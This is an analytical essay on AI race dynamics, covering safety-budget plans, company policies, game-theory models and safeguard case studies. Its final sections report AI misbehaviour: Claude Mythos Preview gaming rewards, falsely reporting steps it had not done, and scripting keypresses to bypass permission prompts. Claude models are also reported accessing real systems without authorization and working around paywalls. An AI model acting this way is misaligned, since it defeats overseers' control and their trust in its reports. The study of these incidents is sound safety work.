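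If the rival gets the same speedup, the lead shrinks in calendar time even though the difference in capability stays the same. The 8-point lead in the earlier example would last two months instead of four. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works through a much more extreme case, using an estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid series of improvements driven by AI research) about five times faster. With 100 times the computing power, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. A three-month reserve could then be far more than a developer needs to stay ahead, or far less if it has to stop for three months.

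Nobody outside OpenAI could have included its position in early August 2026 in such a calculation. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, but didn't publish this until 11 days later, in the same post that disclosed its two-week pause in training. Until then, a rival relying on public information would have missed both a model that put OpenAI further ahead and a delay that set it back. These errors were in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect such errors to cancel out. Secrecy also hides how carefully rivals work, which both companies' rules for responding to rivals depend on.

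### Plans A to D as a scale of leads

Estimates of how much safety work a given lead allows are mostly expert guesswork. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges the possibilities by how much political will exists and how much time it provides. The worst outcome Greenblatt considers is a takeover by misaligned AI systems.

Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled approach to very powerful AI. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for a more focused effort. In Plan C, one company uses its own lead of two to nine months, which allows only a quick and possibly "janky" handover of research to AI systems. In Plan D, the company as a whole gives up almost nothing, and a small internal team with limited computing power does what it can. In Plan E, almost nobody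 makes an effort, and the sensible thing to do is build political will.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published its own version of these plans in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Greenblatt was one of its six authors. Another, Eli Lifland, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the estimates. The third column gives the time from AI that can automate coding to AI capable of taking over.

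| Plan | The 2026 version | Length of this period | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages China's program and spends the extra lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
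| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% |

The differences between these periods suggest how much time each plan adds, though the periods themselves are not leads. Plan C lasts only a tenth of a year (about five weeks) longer than Plan D, yet Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover 15 percentage points higher. Rounding may hide a few more weeks, but the extra time alone can hardly account for the improvement, most of which presumably comes from how the company uses its resources during the period. Adding domestic regulation to Plan C makes the plan last about five months longer, but Lifland puts the chance only five points higher.

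The percentages are judgments, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 7% risk of takeover under Plan A, a quarter of the 28% implied by Lifland's figure, although both had worked on the same scenario. Their numbers are better evidence of how the plans rank than of how much a developer gains from any particular month.

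The scenario presents a lead of a few months as too short for safety work. Under its Plan C, the leading company grudgingly pauses and its competitors catch up. With China closing in, the companies go back to building smarter AI, promising to put 20% of their computing power into safety. The scenario calls this "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because the safety teams are too small, rushed and optimistic about their own work to succeed in a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, according to a summary of an interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox.

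Even the ten-year lead in Plan A is limited. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why the two countries shouldn't wait indefinitely. Agreements break down. The nuclear treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Either side might also hide some of its chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret program running on the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, which is effectively the lead over a cheating rival. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve, until hardware too small for inspectors to find is enough to train a dangerous model.

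The plans that allow more lead time for safety work are also less likely. The five authors who gave estimates put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15%, of Plan C at 10 to 20% and of Plan D at 25 to 50%. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls Plan D the path the world is mostly still on. Greenblatt recommended in 2025 that most effort go into improving Plans C and D. Even an excellent technique may have little chance of being used if it needs three years of lead, whereas one that needs three weeks could help under almost any of the plans.

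### When to spend it

A later, more detailed version of Plan C assumes the company has a lead of one to 12 months, compared with two to nine months in the earlier version. With a one-month lead, the company may have nothing left after it subtracts a reserve, while a 12-month lead lets it stop work on more capable models for most of a year. The plan assumes leaders who are willing to slow down for several months but inclined to go ahead despite a large risk. Even so, its proponents say a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

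They advise the company to spend most of its lead late. It should keep increasing its models' capabilities until the models could automate both AI research and safety research, and then pause. By then AI can do much of the safety work, and researchers can study the kind of system they are worried about instead of a weaker predecessor. The company should still keep part of its lead, because after it hands this research over to AI systems, those systems will have to build safe successors with rivals close behind.

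A company does better to save its lead for a later pause if AI will speed up safety research more than it speeds up the rival. Suppose the lead is six months today. If AI doubles the rival's pace by the time of the pause, the rival will close the same gap in three months. If AI has also made safety research three times as productive, the company can do as much in those three months as it could in nine months today, so it was right to wait. If safety research is only 1.5 times as productive, the company can do only 4.5 months of today's work, and it should have used the lead earlier. AI could well speed up safety research less than it speeds up the rival, because some safety research involves hard conceptual questions on which nobody can easily check an AI's answer.

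A company with an unusually long lead can stop sooner and still have enough left for the later pause. Slowing early also makes sense when a company's security is poor and rivals progress mainly by copying it, because it then loses little of its lead by slowing. In other cases, a company that saves its lead for later risks never getting to use it. That would happen if a theft or a better rival model erased the lead, or if the company's leaders changed their minds when the time came.

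### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set some rules for this in advance. An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress.

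One commitment applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the formula, the share is 100%, and the reserve is whatever lead Anthropic considers too small to be significant. The policy doesn't define this threshold in months.

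Another applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can, regardless of the size of its lead.

The remaining commitment is the only one that mentions cost, and it isn't limited to highly capable models. If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower effort or cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. One company's safeguard can therefore create an obligation for another if it is cheap, but may not if it is expensive.

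OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, by allowing weaker safeguards if another frontier developer produces a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for such a change. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The full framework also limits any change to the capability area concerned and requires OpenAI to share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

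If Anthropic had a twelve-month lead and clear evidence about its competitors, its first commitment would very probably apply to a highly capable model. If it considered three months the smallest significant lead, it might have to delay for up to nine months. With the same lead, OpenAI would have to install its full safeguards unless a rival had already crossed the same threshold without comparable ones. A rival a year behind could have done so, because OpenAI's newest model may be far above the threshold. OpenAI would then have to argue that weaker safeguards on a model a year more advanced than the rival's add no meaningful risk, which would be difficult.

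With a six-month lead, much depends on what Anthropic means by "soon". If six months counts as soon, the first commitment doesn't apply; otherwise, the company would have to delay for up to three months under the same assumption. OpenAI's requirement is the same as at twelve months, though relaxing it becomes somewhat easier to justify as the rival's model becomes more like OpenAI's.

With a one-month lead, Anthropic is almost certainly not bound by its first commitment. If all its close competitors are careful, it must still match them, even if it loses first place by delaying. If one of them is careless, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. OpenAI would still have to apply its full safeguards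 on the day of the decision. A month later, if the rival had released a comparable model with weaker protection, OpenAI could consider whether the four conditions allowed it to reduce its own safeguards.

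## How rivals respond when one developer pays for safety

A rival that sees a developer delay might slow down too, or it might cut its own safety work to take first place. A safety budget based on today's lead leaves out these responses because it assumes that the rival keeps the same pace whatever the developer does. Economists and AI researchers have studied them with game theory, in which each player chooses its best action given what it expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

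### A race in which teams can cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means a lower score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

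If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins, but its lead Δ over the second team limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must drop its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as the second number is at least as large as the first, so the most careful the leader can be is

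leader's safety = Δ / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

With full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, the chance of disaster is 70%, and if it is 0.1 ahead, the chance is 90%. With half the enmity, it can choose a safety level twice its lead, because the second team would rather see a careful rival succeed than win by taking a bigger risk. A developer can therefore choose a safety level higher than its lead if its closest rival doesn't mind losing to it very much.

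More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With full enmity and *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams that know everyone's capabilities and 83% for five, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability. The risk is lower, at 50% and 80%, if no team knows any capabilities, even its own. More teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 4 and half the enmity, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

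Later models also disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose unsafe activity threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the opposite in a model where each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

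In this model, past a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The model is closer to the choice a developer makes about its budget, but it holds the industry's resources fixed, while a new AI company usually brings its own money and chips.

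### When a rival slows down too

In the 2013 model, the teams choose their safety levels once, so no team can reward or punish a rival for its choice. Real developers can watch each other for years. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rivals soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximizing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

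In the model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm is above the threshold, and going further above it never lowers the risk. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

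Two tied firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. The outcome depends on the effective hazard *λ*, a single number for the danger of racing:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

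In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With *λ* at 0.9, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. If the leader slows down while its rival races no matter what, it avoids danger only until the rival catches up, and by then it has lost its lead. Slowing down gives it a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 from racing straight away, so it races. If it instead expects the rival to start pacing after catching up, slowing down is the better choice.

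Even the cooperative outcome is demanding for the leader, which has to give up its entire lead by holding back until its rival catches up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its internal progress for a period *L*, it can speed up and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With *g* at 0.5 and a six-month lag, that lead is three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is no longer an equilibrium if the lag is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that firms can't restart after they stop. If firms also learn late that a rival has stopped, they develop further and the risk of ruin rises.

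Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this, but their finding applies to a one-time choice, where knowing that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other over time, they are less tempted to speed up because they expect their rival to notice and do the same. This is closer to the situation of developers, who make go or no-go decisions repeatedly.

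Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic and argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe wouldn't slow the race at all. A catastrophe harms a developer equally whether the developer or its rival causes it, so the harm cancels out when the developer compares deploying first with deploying second. This is persuasive if the rival will deploy anyway, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival may stop, so waiting can reduce the danger. A firm may also hold back for reasons unrelated to caution. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that first-mover advantages can cause premature deployment, but also that firms may wait to learn from a rival's experiments for free.

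### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies during a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. If a company halves its research share, the period lengthens to 22.1 months rather than doubling to 36. This is partly because total computing power doubles every six months, so the company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. It is also partly because halving the computing power for research slows research by less than half.

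Gan calls the danger at any moment the hazard. Part of it comes from using a model of a given capability, and the rest from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both parts. A year of research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%. A company that slows down is exposed to danger for more months but knows more when it reaches the most dangerous stages. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge lowers the danger by more than the extra months raise it.

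Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*:

value of a month = reduction in *H* / extra months of delay

When all three companies put 50% of their computing power into research, the rate is 8.3% a month, so another month lowers *H* by about 0.083. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

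Each company accepts another month only if its value exceeds a hurdle. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all three to maximize their joint payoff, the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later, and the hurdle is 0.25% a month. For a company deciding alone, there are two further considerations. Its own delay removes only the third of the industry's hazard that comes from its own models, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. It also risks losing a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Each month of head start raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. The full hurdle is

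*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. Delay is therefore 33 times harder to justify for a racing company than under a common rule.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
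|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest for the prize accounts for more or less of this gap depending on which of two causes Gan removes first. The other cause is that each company counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If Gan removes the other cause first, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. They differ so much because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard in effect gives three times the weight to every benefit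 of speed, including its better odds of winning the prize.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average. So whether racing for the prize is the main problem depends partly on how dangerous full speed is.

When one company restrains itself, the benefit is much smaller than under a common rule. If it cuts its research share to 0.06% and its rivals are free to respond, they cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. By Gan's formula, it would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted, so their response contributes only about four percentage points. A milder cut to 10% lowers the probability to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule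 at 10%.

Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also expect rivals to slow down if one firm credibly commits to being careful. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with the value each company keeps even if it loses. If the prize is relatively small, they speed up. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so rivals don't react to a small cut.

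In this model, companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Real releases come late, leave out private research and help foreign competitors, so they would slow the race less.

### What the calibration assumes

The 18 months under racing is an input that Gan took from a worked example published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026. The 75% probability of catastrophe, the number of companies and a 40% probability under a regime in which government caps the risk come from the same example, and all are the project's judgments. Gan assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power, then chose *κ* so that racing companies would put exactly 50% into research. The 69 months is a result that depends on all of these inputs.

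The result also depends on the companies' payoffs, which exclude revenue from customers during the takeoff and the public benefits of having better AI sooner. Holding capability research to 0.06% of computing power therefore barely lowers those payoffs in the model. The payoffs also exclude the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The version with at most 12 months of delay is more relevant to a real decision, and in that version the probability of catastrophe under the common rule is still 47%.

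The calibration fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes 50% research an equilibrium. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, so the method doesn't work for much of that range. Gan's alternative is to keep *κ* at its baseline value. With a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, companies then put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. The race gets faster, but it no longer matches the assumed speed.

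The calibration also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% hurdle that companies would have with no prize at stake, so they would go faster than assumed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median probabilities of 5 to 10%. They don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. Still, someone who agrees with the typical researcher has little reason to rely on Gan's percentages.

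### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centers. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), published by Axios, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

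The accord calls for four layers of protection at each company. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It is voluntary and has no penalties, though the signatories left open the possibility of later writing the four layers into law.

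For that reason, Gan argues, it won't slow the race. Putting more computing power into research still improves a company's odds of winning the prize by as much as before, so its hurdle stays at 8.3% a month. Requiring the four layers by law wouldn't change this. Companies wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to slow down, because each would gain by breaking it.

The audits could still make the race safer by getting companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. They would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. If they had the same safety share but followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

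The argument is strongest for audits that examine safety work without the power to delay anything. But a board committee could halt a training run until the company fixed a problem the auditor found, which would slow the company down. Gan's model doesn't include the oversight process, so it can't show how often this would happen. If rivals were a month behind, the committee would face the same pressure as the chief executive.

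### An experiment with human players

These models assume that companies calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Choosing Unsafe earned a player more immediately and moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but it also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

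The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's actual risk was proportional to how often they chose Unsafe. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These findings are more tentative because the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the null results.

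The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, for a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice made the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but the effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates imply that the effect of being ahead disappeared or slightly reversed.

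The experiment makes it more plausible that a visible shortcut by one developer encourages others to take shortcuts, even when their own risk hasn't changed. It is poor evidence of how often companies would do this. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in the economic models harms everyone, so the experiment couldn't test whether a shared danger makes people hold back. Players also saw every move their opponent made, but a company may not learn for months that a rival has skipped a safeguard. Large companies also decide through committees and must answer to lawyers and investors. What developers have paid for or postponed is more direct evidence.

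### Whether savings go to safety or to speed

Suppose researchers cut the delay a safeguard causes from two months to two weeks. The developer could use the six weeks it saves to add further safeguards, or it could release its model six weeks earlier.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when precautions require less capability, teams at first use all the capability this frees to add more safety. Two teams with full enmity, *µ* = 0.5 and no information about capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.25. If precautions required half as much capability, each team would choose 0.5 and sacrifice as much capability as before. Further reductions make the teams faster only after they reach full safety.

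In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety research by moving faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and no company changed its pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tested, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. When safety research is better, another month of delay removes less hazard, so a company has less reason to wait.

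Neither model establishes what a company would do with the six weeks. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, so the companies can't choose to increase it. A technique that achieved the same safety with less computing power wouldn't speed up the race, because the companies already have computing power that they prefer to use for customers rather than the race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheaper safety work could change which kind of race takes place. Suppose the hazard in their example is 0.9 at any distance above the safety threshold. If cheaper safety work raises the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.9, the upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.2 and racing stops being an equilibrium. Firms that were already pacing would use the whole improvement for speed, developing almost twice as fast with no more risk than before. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance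 above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

A cheaper safety technique also leaves a firm with more resources for everything else. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, enough of the extra resources can go to safety to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives. Past the critical number of firms, where AGI is already expected to leave the firms building it worse off, extra resources make it more dangerous. If savings from a cheaper safeguard work the same way, they would help most where there are few serious competitors.

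## What developers have paid for, postponed or dropped

In 2025 and 2026, developers generally adopted cheap safeguards and postponed or dropped expensive ones, as would be expected if cost decided the matter, though there were some exceptions. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, which has described its safeguards and its reasons at length but has said much less about what the safeguards cost.

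### The ASL-3 protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which applied as models reached certain capabilities. ASL-3 was for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but the policy also required ASL-3 when the company couldn't show that a model was well below that capability threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which shares a system card with Opus 4, under the older ASL-2 standard.

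To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorize access to the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, to make it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed.

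Anthropic said the classifiers added "only moderate compute overhead" and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) called the cost of ASL-3 to its operations reasonable, without giving a total. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes the staff work that compute figures leave out. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep updating both. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

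Starting early made the safeguards less of a burden for Anthropic. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on them because it expected future models to need them, although Claude Sonnet 3.7, its most recent model at the time, did not. This allowed it to test and refine the safeguards before they were needed. Anthropic may have acted early because it had time to spare, but this is an inference, since the announcement doesn't discuss its lead over its rivals.

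Karnofsky gives the policy much of the credit. He believes that without something like it, only some teams would have prioritized jailbreak resistance, and the result would have been weak. Publishing a report on the safeguards also made them harder to remove. When someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

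Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. Some staff thought the ASL-3 standard should stop even a skilled employee with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that one without limiting outgoing data at all. A company can meet a standard more easily if it also decides what the standard means. Critics noticed the ambiguity too. In May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening an earlier promise just as the new protections took effect.

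### Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than its predecessors, because it had started to game its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training tasks.

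Anthropic had let staff use earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. For this model, it added a 24-hour review first, according to its *System Card* (2026). During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agentic tools, where it could act on the company's own systems. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including replaying a week of real staff requests to coding agents and trying to get the model to steal its own weights.

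The model refused to steal anything, and the team found no sign of coherent harmful goals. The team did find that the model sometimes falsely reported completing steps and submitted proofs it had identified as wrong. Research leaders approved wider internal use, which began on 24 February.

The most worrying behavior appeared only after the review. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Its monitoring also found that an early version had started a second agent and written a script to simulate a keypress whenever that agent needed permission for a command. The review missed this kind of behavior partly because the team had only one day and concentrated on the most blatant problems, while rare failures show up only in large numbers of long sessions. A longer review with more users might have caught more, but giving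 more people access would have defeated the purpose of holding the model back.

The review was affordable and on time, but it didn't work well enough on the most important failures. Anthropic still considers it worthwhile and plans to repeat it. One planned improvement is to rehearse the tests on an earlier version of the model, which should make better use of the same 24 hours.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. The company stressed that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The version of the policy adopted six weeks earlier no longer mentioned cyber operations,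 which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment.

Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview to the general public, but it hasn't said how much they would have been worth. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the model substantially outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several benchmarks in Anthropic's own tests. Customers who couldn't get it had no obviously better model to switch to, and Anthropic's own researchers kept using it. This probably reduced what Anthropic lost by restricting the model, though its stated reason for the restriction was the danger of cyberattacks.

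The restriction also postponed public access to a model of this class by about two months, and Anthropic used the time to develop safeguards for it. In June, Anthropic (2026) released its next model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards against cyber misuse and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 ran without them for selected partners.

### Staff, training time and internet access

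The largest documented demand on Anthropic's resources was staff time. In early April, its security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses, because autonomous agents were becoming more common within the company and Mythos had become valuable enough to steal. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If those engineers spent two months on this on average, their move took about 25 person-years away from product work.

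The same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring systems that models train on. It had been producing them faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the roughly month-long freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments. The company hasn't said how much the freeze slowed training. Some of the work would have been worth doing even without any concern for safety, since a model that learns to cheat on tasks is also a worse product.

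On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, moved high-risk tests into more strongly isolated environments, and extended monitoring to many more of its internal agents. Most training had resumed by the end of August.

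OpenAI had also stopped some training that month, so neither it nor Anthropic lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both were slowing or pausing parts of their work, but that "neither is stopping."

In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around barriers to data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as significantly less severe than in the summer's incidents.

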